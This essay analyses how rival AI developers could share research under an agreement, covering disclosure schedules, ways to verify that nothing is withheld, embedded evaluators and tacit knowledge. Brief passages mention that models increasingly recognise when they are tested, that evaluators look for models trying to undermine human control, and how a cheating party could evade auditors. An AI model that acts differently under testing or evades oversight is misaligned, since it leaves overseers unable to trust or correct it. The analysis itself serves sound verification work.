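Either schedule could result from a modest forecasting error. A transfer every two periods would be right if the leader made discoveries 25% faster than it does, and a transfer every three periods would be right if it made them 17% more slowly. Forecasts of AI progress are rarely that accurate.

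Even a perfect forecast of the average pace of research would not keep the gap at 2. If the parties alternated between waiting two periods and waiting three, the schedule would match that pace, but chance would still push the gap up or down, and nothing would bring it back. After 25 periods, the leader would have had to transfer ten discoveries, but there would be only a 16% chance that it had made exactly ten.

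The parties might not even agree on what they were forecasting. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and other experts tried to define a threefold acceleration of AI progress by growth in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with improvements in how well developers use it. They worded the question as carefully as they could, but some forecasters still seem to have understood it differently. That matters less in a survey than in an agreement between two rivals whose schedule depended on the answer, who would probably have to settle the definition first.

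A milestone agreement could avoid the forecast by making each disclosure due a fixed time after the achievement. The laggard would then receive the listed discoveries as it would under a rolling cut-off, but it would never receive the others. If the list covered half of the leader's discoveries, the other half would add 0.2 units per period to the gap, or five units over 25 periods.

### When the laggard cannot see discoveries

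Stafford and Trager analyse a fixed schedule in an extension of their model called Hidden Discoveries. The laggard can't observe whether the leader has discovered anything in a given period, so matched sharing is impossible and the leader hands over one unit every K periods. If the leader misses a transfer, or the laggard does any research, the bargain ends and both parties revert to what they would do without one.

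When the leader misses a transfer, the laggard cannot tell whether the leader was unlucky and has run out of discoveries that the laggard lacks, or is withholding them. The laggard ends the bargain in either case, because if it accepted bad luck as an excuse, a leader with plenty to share could use the same excuse. The agreement therefore always carries some risk of collapsing even if nobody has cheated.

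The bargain can survive this. Using numerical calculations, Stafford and Trager found that both parties would still keep to such a schedule if three conditions hold:

- The chance of a discovery in each period (ν) is in a middle range.
- The benefit of each discovery (α) is in a middle range.
- The chance that any given discovery is TAI (θ) is low enough.

If discoveries are rare, the leader soon has nothing to hand over. The leader may also get so far ahead that it no longer fears the laggard if discoveries are very frequent. A high benefit per discovery presumably tempts both parties to defect, as in the basic model. When each discovery is unlikely to be TAI, the bargain should last longer, so both parties have more to lose by breaking it.

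This result is encouraging because the laggard in this extension has no monitoring at all, and a real laggard would have some. But it is weaker evidence for milestone disclosure than it might appear, because the leader still hands over whole units that both sides recognise, and the laggard can tell at once whether a delivery contains one. With real research, a leader that had run out could send something trivial and call it a milestone. The parties in the extension also know the average pace of discovery and expect it to stay the same.

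### If research speeds up

Suppose the chance of a discovery doubles to 0.8 per period just after the parties sign. Matched sharing needs no change, because the leader hands over units twice as often and the gap stays at 2. Stafford and Trager count it as a strength of their basic rule that rapid discovery does not affect the gap.

A rolling cut-off still covers five periods, but those periods now contain more research. In the first five periods after the acceleration, the leader makes four discoveries on average and delivers only the two or so it made before the acceleration. After that, deliveries speed up too, and the gap settles at an average of 4. The gap is exactly 2 only 5% of the time and 3 or more 94% of the time. The parties would have to halve the delay to bring the average back to 2.

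A fixed schedule does worse because the gap never stabilizes. With a transfer every three periods, the leader hands over units equal to 83% of its new discoveries at the old pace but only 42% at the new one. With a transfer every two periods, the share is 125% at the old pace, which reduces the leader's initial advantage, and 63% at the new one.

| Rule | Average gap after 12 periods at 0.4 discoveries per period | Average gap after 12 periods at 0.8 discoveries per period |
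| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched sharing | 2 | 2 |
| Rolling cut-off of five periods | 2 | 4 |
| One unit every 2 periods | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| One unit every 3 periods | 2.8 | 7.6 |

The averages for the fixed schedules don't account for agreements that break down along the way. Twelve periods is a sensible length for the comparison because, at the faster pace, TAI arrives after 12.5 periods on average instead of 25. The faster pace keeps the two-period schedule from running out, but it also makes the gap widen rapidly.

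Even matched sharing might no longer work once discoveries come faster. A laggard that raced could catch up sooner, and the leader could get further ahead, so a gap of 2 might no longer be the one at which both parties cooperate.

Progress that keeps accelerating is harder on a fixed delay than a single jump. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and only about three more to finish. With the scenario's figures filled in, the share F of the distance covered after t months is

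F = −log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)).

Suppose the leader delivers all its research with a six-month delay and the laggard can use all of it. The laggard is behind by 10% of the whole distance at month 6, 20% at month 12, and 71% at month 18. The leader has kept every promise and the delay has not changed, but the leader covered most of the distance in the last six months. These figures are illustrative, and real progress may not accelerate so sharply. If it does, a delay that looks modest when the parties sign could exclude nearly everything the laggard cares about by the end.

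Acceleration may also differ between fields. METR's *Q* (2026), an August analysis of public records, found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical discovery somewhat, while the discovery of optimisations showed no dramatic change. Over time, a twelve-month delay across all three fields would have covered far more vulnerabilities but a similar number of optimisations.

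Changes of pace are also hard to predict. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, reasoning models arrived and developers began relying more on reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power to answer questions. Negotiators drafting a schedule a year earlier would have had to predict these changes, or at least their effect on the pace of research.

### Combining the rules

The parties could repair some of these faults by adding conditions to a rolling cut-off. A cap on the gap would require the leader to hand over its oldest undelivered discovery early whenever it holds more than two. A floor would let the leader keep its two newest discoveries even after they fall due.

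| Rule | Gap below 2, exactly 2 and above 2 at 0.4 discoveries per period | Gap below 2, exactly 2 and above 2 at 0.8 discoveries per period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling cut-off alone | 34%, 35%, 32% | 1%, 5%, 94% |
| With a cap of 2 | 34%, 66%, 0% | 1%, 99%, 0% |
| With a floor of 2 | 0%, 68%, 32% | 0%, 6%, 94% |
| With both | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

The cap protects the laggard against both lucky runs and acceleration. The floor protects the leader during a slow spell, but it does nothing about acceleration and gives the leader an excuse to hold back old research. With both rules, the leader always keeps exactly its two newest discoveries, which is the same as matched sharing, so the parties would again have to watch and count every discovery.

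Early disclosure of listed milestones is a rougher version of the cap that does not require a full count. The leader would deliver all its research after five periods but must disclose the listed milestones sooner. This makes most sense when a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. Suppose one discovery in ten is worth ten ordinary ones. Under a plain rolling cut-off, the leader would hold at least one of these large discoveries 18% of the time. If it had to disclose each of them by the end of the following period, that would fall to 4%.

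The cut-off also makes up for the list's main weakness. If nobody thought to list an important discovery, the laggard would still receive it five periods later instead of never. The leader would also have less to fear from an incomplete list, because it could keep unlisted work to itself for the full delay. But it would lose most of its head start on its best work, so it might insist on a very short list.

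The parties could also deal with acceleration by measuring the delay in capability instead of months. The leader could owe everything it knew when its best model scored eight points lower on an agreed capability index. At the recent frontier trend of 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, this is a delay of almost six months. If progress doubled in speed, the delay would shrink to about three months without renegotiation. However, the index is imprecise, and a six-point confidence interval like the one for GPT-5.3 Codex would cover three-quarters of the agreed delay.

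A fixed schedule needs a different solution because it has its own problem: an unlucky leader with nothing left to share looks like a dishonest one. The agreement could let the leader postpone a transfer if a neutral inspector confirmed that it had nothing left to share. With a transfer every three periods, an honest leader would need such an inspection before TAI in only about one case in twelve. Matched sharing would instead require someone to monitor the leader's research all the time.

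## Checking that nothing is withheld

In a technology-sharing agreement, the laggard has to check that the leader has delivered everything it owes, and the leader has to check that the laggard is not doing the forbidden research.

Checking that the leader has withheld nothing is harder than checking that the laggard has kept a promise not to do a certain kind of research, though both involve showing that something doesn't exist. Any trace of the forbidden research, whether a hidden data centre or a single experiment, is evidence that the laggard broke its promise. The leader may do as much research as it likes, so the same traces don't show that it withheld anything. An inspector has to find out what the leader has discovered and compare that with what it delivered. Forbidden research also takes people and chips for months, while withholding a finished discovery takes almost no effort.

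Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because a state's declaration can be correct without being complete. Before 1991, the IAEA mostly checked the material that states had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared civilian one. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. A withheld training method may be harder to find than the buildings and material that nuclear inspectors look for, because it may be only a few lines of code.

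Milestone disclosure needs a narrower check, since the inspector only has to look for results on the list. Total research transparency would make the search much easier, but few leaders would accept it. Rivals using cut-off delivery would probably have to combine several methods.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashed research logs | Records that the leader changed or removed later | Work that nobody logged |
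| Resident auditors | Research in the archive but not in the delivery | Research outside their access, or that they don't understand |
| Comparing experiments with compute used | Large undeclared experiments | Small experiments and false labels |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment that staff know about | Secrets held by a few loyal people or by AI agents |
| Comparing products with disclosed methods | Capabilities that the delivery can't explain | Discoveries the leader keeps for internal use |

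In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes versions of most of these methods. The paper is about how governments could check a ban on research, so the methods need some adaptation to check a delivery.

### Logs that nobody can rewrite

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning with 2cf24dba. The string for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3 and is different throughout. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

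The leader could use hashes to commit to its research logs without revealing them. Each night, its computers would combine the day's log with the previous night's hash, compute a new hash from the result and send it to the laggard. When the log fell due a year later, the leader would hand it over and the laggard would repeat the calculation. If anyone had changed even a single figure, the hashes wouldn't match.

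Hashing every entry separately would be more useful. If the leader logged 400 experiments one day and later reveals 390, the laggard knows that ten are missing, and an auditor can ask to see those ten. The leader would have to add a random string to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, the laggard could guess likely entries and test its guesses against the hashes.

A fingerprint proves that a record existed by a certain night, but not that the discovery was new at the time. A leader that wanted a result to fall after the cut-off could log it late or not at all. The best protection is probably to have the computing system write the log, so that no experiment can start without an entry. Scher mentions something similar, a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code that auditors could inspect later.

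### Auditors and computing records

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at AI companies. Under a technology-sharing agreement, resident auditors could read the leader's archive confidentially and tell the laggard only whether the delivery was complete.

Auditors couldn't read everything, and random samples would often miss important omissions. Suppose the leader ran 100,000 experiments and withheld 100 of them. An auditor who examined 1,000 at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of those withheld. If the leader withheld only the ten experiments behind its best discovery, the chance would fall to about 10%. Since a few innovations account for most of the progress in training efficiency, a leader that wanted to cheat would do best to withhold very little.

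Auditors could instead start with the leader's largest training runs and check that every method used in them appears in a delivery or isn't due yet. Scher proposes a similar review to enforce a ban. A covert project might develop a method on a few hidden chips, but would then want to use it on a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. A leader likewise gains little from a training method until it trains a large model with it. This seems the most promising check on withholding, though it would miss discoveries the leader was saving for later and could miss improvements in data.

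AI systems could do much of the reading. Scher imagines an automated reviewer that reports only possible violations, so that human inspectors never see the company's other secrets. Under the agreement, it could compare the company's archive with what was delivered and report anything missing from the delivery. The inspectors would need proof that the reviewer had processed every file and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged it.

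An auditor could also compare the experiments the leader declares with the compute it used. The auditor would measure the total output of the leader's chips, subtract the compute for each declared job and ask about the remainder. This works well for large experiments, but many useful ones are small. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that around half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had each needed less than eight H100 chips' worth of computing capacity, or about 10²¹ calculations in total. If a leader used 10²⁶ calculations a year and the auditor could account for all but 1%, the remainder would be enough for 1,000 projects of that size.

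### People who know about the research

An employee may know that a discovery is missing even if the records look perfect. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have an explicit right to interview a facility's staff, and an AI agreement could include the same right. It could also pay people who report withheld research. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects because of their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If whistleblowers would be in danger at home, Scher suggests offering asylum to them and their families.

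The chance that someone reports a withheld discovery depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 300 people know, there is a 95% chance that at least one will report it. With 50 people the chance is 39%, and with three it is only 3%. Staff would also need access to the list of what the leader has delivered. Otherwise, a researcher could see a withheld discovery every day and assume that the laggard had received it months ago.

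AI agents weaken this check, because a company whose agents do most of the research needs fewer people who understand it. Inspectors could read the agents' written records instead, and Scher notes that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees. But a company can edit or delete those records, so this would work only if they were kept secure.

Scher also suggests that companies submit regular statements of compliance signed by at least five employees from different divisions. This takes little effort and would make accidental omissions less likely. Scher expects it to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, which could presumably choose five people who knew nothing about the withheld research.

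### What products reveal

If a leader releases a model that its disclosed methods can't explain, it may be hiding something. An auditor could use the delivered methods to train a smaller version and see whether it performed as well as expected. But a shortfall could also arise because the leader had better data or more compute, or because the auditor made mistakes. Scher warns that researchers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities from what went into it, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. An unexplained gain is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the leader withheld anything.

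Stafford and Trager rely on a version of this check. They argue that the leader can probably hide a research gain only if it doesn't turn the gain into a commercial product. The leader could still get closer to TAI in secret, but they don't think this matters much, because a cooperating laggard has already given up on reaching TAI first.

This argument was more convincing in 2022 than it is now. A company can use an unreleased model to do research, and so benefit from a discovery that no customer has seen. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of how much this was happening at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the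 benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. But even a modest speedup would be a large benefit, and a company could get it from models it never releases.

Suppose hidden tools raise the leader's pace in the worked example from 0.4 discoveries per period to 0.6, while it continues to deliver 0.4. The gap would grow by one unit every five periods. This growth is enough to end the bargain, since the leader prefers to race at a gap of 3. So the laggard has good reason to care about hidden progress even if it never expects to reach TAI first, because a leader far enough ahead can ignore the laggard's threat to race.

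Selling a product doesn't necessarily reveal the discovery behind it either. If a new method halves the cost of training, the leader can sell the same model at the same price and keep the savings. Even when customers notice an improvement, they usually can't tell what caused it.

Stafford and Trager's argument still has some force, because a company that keeps its best model off the market gives up revenue. That loss may deter a leader that needs the money from hiding a major capability for years. It is much less likely to deter a state, or a company that withholds each model for only a few months.

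### A laggard that researches in secret

In an extension of their model called Hidden Research, Stafford and Trager analyse what happens when the leader can't observe the laggard's research at all. The laggard can secretly look for discoveries of its own while it continues to receive the leader's. It may reach TAI first if its research goes well, and otherwise it is no further behind than when the agreement began.

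The laggard can't use its secret discoveries extensively, because the leader would notice, so it gets the full benefit only once it starts researching openly. Its secret research can also cause a failure, in which case the leader would know that the laggard had cheated and would end the agreement.

Stafford and Trager's calculations show that the laggard gains by cheating for some parameter values, so the leader foresees this and refuses to share anything. For other values, the bargain holds even if no one monitors the laggard. This happens, for instance, when TAI is likely to be many periods away, or when failures are very likely or very damaging. The laggard's chance of winning is then too small to justify paying for its own research and risking an accident.

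The risk of accidents helps expose cheating, but it may be a weak safeguard. If secret research had a 5% chance of causing a failure each period, the laggard would have a 28% chance of avoiding one for 25 periods, the average time the leader takes to reach TAI in the worked example. If the risk were 1%, that chance would be 78%. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that secret tests would probably be smaller and therefore safer. They argue that some laggards would forgo secret research even if it could never cause a failure, because they would save money and receive the leader's discoveries anyway.

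Internal use weakens this result too. The model leaves out the possibility that a laggard could use its hidden discoveries to speed up its own research without deploying anything the leader could see, in which case it might not have to wait for the benefits.

Stafford and Trager also think a little cheating could help an agreement. A laggard that can do some research in secret may accept terms it would otherwise refuse, and the leader may tolerate this if the laggard can't do enough to catch up. Stafford and Trager expect large-scale cheating to require hiring and purchases that outsiders would probably notice. That is plausible for a project with thousands of staff, but AI agents would make it easier to avoid hiring.

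### What makes forbidden research visible

Scher identifies several features of AI research that affect how easily governments could verify compliance with a ban. The most helpful is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a lot of compute to find out which are worth pursuing. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the field. Most people and companies would also stop if governments made the research illegal. Scher informally guesses that the total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, depending on how credible the enforcement was.

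However, the early stages of research need very little hardware. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed less than a tenth of the monitoring threshold. The draft therefore also includes a separate ban on dangerous research, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means.

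Of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's later paper, eight concern covert projects, 12 concern organisations that have declared themselves, and five concern the use of known chips. The other three would keep dangerous AI systems, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects, and automated reviews of code and AI use to work best at declared companies. The hardest problem is a secret data centre. A covert project needs both chips and experts today, but it will need only chips once AI can do the research.

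Several of these mechanisms would also be easier to apply to a laggard than to a leader. Inspectors can reject a laggard's research plan before the work begins, or configure its chips to run only approved models. Neither measure would show whether a leader had delivered its discoveries.

### How long monitoring can hold an agreement together

*Agreements Have a Clock* is about how much monitoring an agreement needs. Gan models two countries that both pause their capability research for 36 months. Neither shares anything with the other, so the results apply only to checking for forbidden research.

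In the model, monitoring has the same chance each month of discovering a secret advance. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its own research and the two countries race. The time available is the follower's catch-up time, which starts at 12 months and shrinks as both countries' stocks of chips grow.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1 from a race. If q is the chance of discovery in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

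q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 32%. With 12 months to respond, that takes monitoring with about a 3% chance of success each month. This is surprisingly weak. A secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time, so the monitoring works only if the countries' payoffs really are close to those in the model. A government that cared more about preventing a successful advance than about deterring one would want much more.

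As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to keep q at 32%. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, the monitoring needed exceeds this limit once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
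| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Leader takes one month to restart | 7.9 months | 14.8 |
| Leader takes two months to restart | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |

Each row changes only one thing, so the extra months from safety research and from cheaper monitoring can't be added together. Shared safety standards help because they make cooperation less likely to end in catastrophe, which makes it more valuable to both countries. Gan's analysis stops applying at 31.8 months, because the leader is then due to restart in 4.2 months anyway, before a cheating follower could catch up.

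All these dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, although in the same example the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final milestone first. The dates also depend on how tempted the leader is to cheat. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that time also shrinks as the stocks of chips grow, cooperation lasts only until month 12.4. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, so cooperation can't begin at the original monitoring cost.

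Gan also replaced the chosen risks with those from the model's own scenario, in which a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At first, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than start such a race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Cooperation becomes possible only after 6.1 months of safety research and lasts until month 10.4.

This time limit should be less of a problem for a technology-sharing bargain, because the leader doesn't pause. In Gan's model, a leader that puts about 0.9% of its compute into capability research can stay ahead indefinitely, as long as both countries' research capacity grows at the same rate. But the model doesn't include deliveries of research, which would help a cheating laggard catch up. The time available to respond would also still matter. If it halves, monitoring has to be twice as likely to succeed each month to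 deter cheating equally well.

### The access that evaluators have now

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. SecureBio and Accenture are also working with the company as evaluators.

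METR had already spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica, the METR team saw performance data for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. That is much of the information an auditor would need in order to look for withheld research. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

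METR's work shows that outsiders can reach their own conclusions from confidential evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also reveal when Anthropic had redacted evidence, and whether a finding depended significantly on that evidence. Under a similar arrangement in a bargain, the auditor could tell the laggard that a delivery was incomplete, and perhaps how serious the omission was, without describing the withheld discovery.

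OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Each evaluator gets the access OpenAI thinks the task requires, which can include source code, training data and unfinished models. METR's first assessment, for example, covers misbehaviour in a single reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest so far.

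According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control. Mowshowitz reports that they may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The restriction on publishing would be a serious problem in an AI development agreement, where an employee's word might be the only evidence of a withheld discovery.

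Evaluators need to see a company's internal work even to assess safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. The same access would help an auditor find discoveries that the company was using but not selling. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

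The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds a voluntary commitment to hire auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the six signatories accepted in early December. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. None of these deadlines is for the auditors to finish their work.

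These auditors would probably not detect withheld research. A company could satisfy every safety control while keeping all its discoveries to itself. These commitments also don't require signatories to share research with rivals, so the auditors have no list of deliveries to check.

Embedded evaluators are more likely to come across a withheld discovery, especially at Anthropic, but they look for dangerous behaviour and have no mandate to tell a competitor what they find. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work, such as compute and training information, is too commercially sensitive to publish. A laggard would want the auditor to examine that information. It would also want a say in choosing the auditor, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have each chosen their own.

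## What a rival can use, and sharing models or money instead

Even if an auditor confirmed that the leader had delivered everything it owed, the laggard might be able to use only part of it. To apply the research, the laggard needs practical skill, staff who understand the material, and enough computing power and data. Stafford and Trager's model leaves this problem out.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

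People can write down explicit knowledge, such as a formula or a computer program, and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but can't fully explain. For example, most people who ride a bicycle couldn't teach it with a list of instructions.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied how much of this kind of knowledge goes into nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, anyone who wanted the weapons later would partly have to reinvent them.

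MacKenzie and Spinardi's main evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is how long other countries took to copy the first plutonium bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the project top priority, but copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

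These delays don't measure tacit knowledge alone, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium. This took a massive effort in the Soviet Union, which the war had devastated. An AI laggard could similarly have a complete training recipe but too few chips to use it.

A case from physics avoids this problem. Russian scientists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western laboratories only managed to repeat the measurement in 1999, about 20 years later. They had been trying for only some of those years. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

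There is also evidence that outsiders can do a lot without help. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified material. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. But they only had to produce a design, and much of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe concerns turning a design into a working device. A lack of tacit knowledge probably slows down a competent copier rather than stopping it.

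In AI, an experienced researcher may know which fluctuations in a training run are harmless and which mean the run will fail. The leader could pass on some of this knowledge by sending staff to teach the laggard's researchers. The parties could count the hours of teaching but would find it much harder to tell whether the teachers had held anything back.

### A laggard that stops doing research

How much a laggard can use depends as much on its own skill as on the leader's explanations. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related subjects, and that firms often develop it as a by-product of their own research.

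Cohen and Levinthal's statistical evidence comes from American firms' research spending. After allowing for other differences between industries, they found that in chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending relative to sales was higher where more knowledge leaked to competitors. One would normally expect such leaks to discourage spending, but they suggest that firms did more research partly to learn from one another. This evidence is indirect, because they measured spending rather than how well firms used outside knowledge. One of their two statistical methods also gave a slightly weaker result.

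They also describe an extreme case they call "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise which new developments are important. The longer it waits, the more it costs to rebuild its expertise, so it may never return. Hiring experts is of limited help because newcomers need time to learn how the firm works.

A laggard that joins a technology-sharing bargain promises to stop some of the work that would help it understand the research it receives. Its threat to resume racing would also become less credible as its researchers left or fell out of practice. Stafford and Trager's model leaves out this loss of skill, so a laggard that has done nothing for 20 periods is as likely to make a discovery in the next one as a laggard that never stopped.

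A small loss would upset the worked example. Suppose the leader hands over one unit for each discovery, but the laggard can use only 80% of what it receives. The gap then grows by an average of 0.08 units per period and reaches 3 after about 12.5 periods, half the average time to TAI. At that gap, the leader would rather race. The leader could compensate by delivering five units for every four discoveries, but the parties would then have to measure how much the laggard had learned, and the laggard could get more by pretending not to understand.

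A better solution may be to let the laggard reproduce the results it receives. Its researchers would stay in practice without advancing the frontier, though they would also maintain skills they could use to break the agreement. They would need suitable hardware, since some methods bring large gains only at a scale the laggard can't afford.

### Reproducing AI research from papers and code

AI research should be easier to copy than a bomb, because much of it is computer code. But a paper leaves out a lot of detail. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) say that a paper "lossily compresses" the work behind it.

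*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce results from 100 papers presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers chose one result from each paper in advance, usually from whichever experiment supporting the main claim needed the fewest resources. Four agents each tried to reproduce each result once, using whatever the paper's authors had released. The table gives the best agent's success rate for each kind of release.

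| What the authors had released | Number of papers | Best agent's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code, though the data were public | 33 | 15% |

The rows roughly match what a leader might agree to deliver. The laggard would be in the second row if the leader refused to share weights, and in the third if the leader shared only papers. The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the strongest agent did significantly better with everything than without code.

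The agents used less than a fifth of the computing time available to them, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain the failures. Their most common mistake was to write their own version of a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. For seven papers, the released files also contained a setting that differed from the one in the paper. A laggard could run into the same kind of discrepancy even if the leader were honest.

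These rates probably understate what the best agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target, and nobody had checked whether a person could have hit it on the same hardware. An earlier effort they cite reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code, but those papers were older and the work took much longer. On the other hand, the experiments were small, and the agents may have seen some of the code during training.

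People working with agents had mixed results too. In a 2026 event that lasted 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML, another leading conference. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, they verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers but fully reproduced only 266 (about 12%). For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. So if a laggard failed to reproduce a delivered method, it would be hard to tell whether the leader had left something out or the laggard had made a mistake.

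One experiment suggests that agents can learn to fill in some of the details a paper omits. Falck and colleagues removed figures from well-known papers and trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to recreate them by running experiments. Faraday directs a larger coding agent, and it had an hour and one-seventh of a chip for each figure. It did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on. An AI judge scored the results, and human experts broadly agreed with it on a sample. Newer models have since replaced both of Faraday's competitors.

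There is much less evidence on how long a rival takes to match a frontier method. DeepSeek needed only four months to match o1, but it was already doing related research, which a laggard under this kind of agreement might have given up. Estimates of how many months Chinese models are behind don't measure this either, because they combine the effects of methods, data and chips. A strong rival with the full recipe probably needs months rather than years, if it has kept its researchers and has enough compute.

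AI agents make the problem smaller, especially if the leader delivers code. Each attempt in the test by Salunkhe and colleagues cost about $12, so a laggard could afford to try most small experiments many times. Agents also leave written records of their work, including mistakes and abandoned ideas that a human researcher might never write down. If agents did most of the leader's research, a delivery that included those records could contain much of the know-how that used to stay in people's heads.

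Agents help less with a method that works only in a very large training run, because each attempt is expensive even if the agents are cheap. A laggard negotiating a delivery should probably prioritize code and experiment records over papers, and ask for some help from the leader's staff with the largest runs.

### Serving the model to rivals

The parties could avoid many of these difficulties by sharing finished models instead of research. In a footnote, Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could let the laggard use a technology through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The laggard would get the benefit of the research without learning how the model works.

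A more detailed version from 2026, called internal model transparency, requires a company to offer a model to researchers at rival companies once it lets its own staff use that model. This is meant to make companies less eager to automate AI research by removing the advantage of having the best tool for it.

Suppose one company has the best coding model and another has the best scientific data. At present, the first can use its coding model to build a better science model than its rival's. If it had to share the coding model, the second company could use it too, with its better data. The first company would have paid to develop the coding model, but its rival might benefit more from it. Each company would then have a reason to spend its money elsewhere and let others develop such tools, so progress might slow even if no one set a limit.

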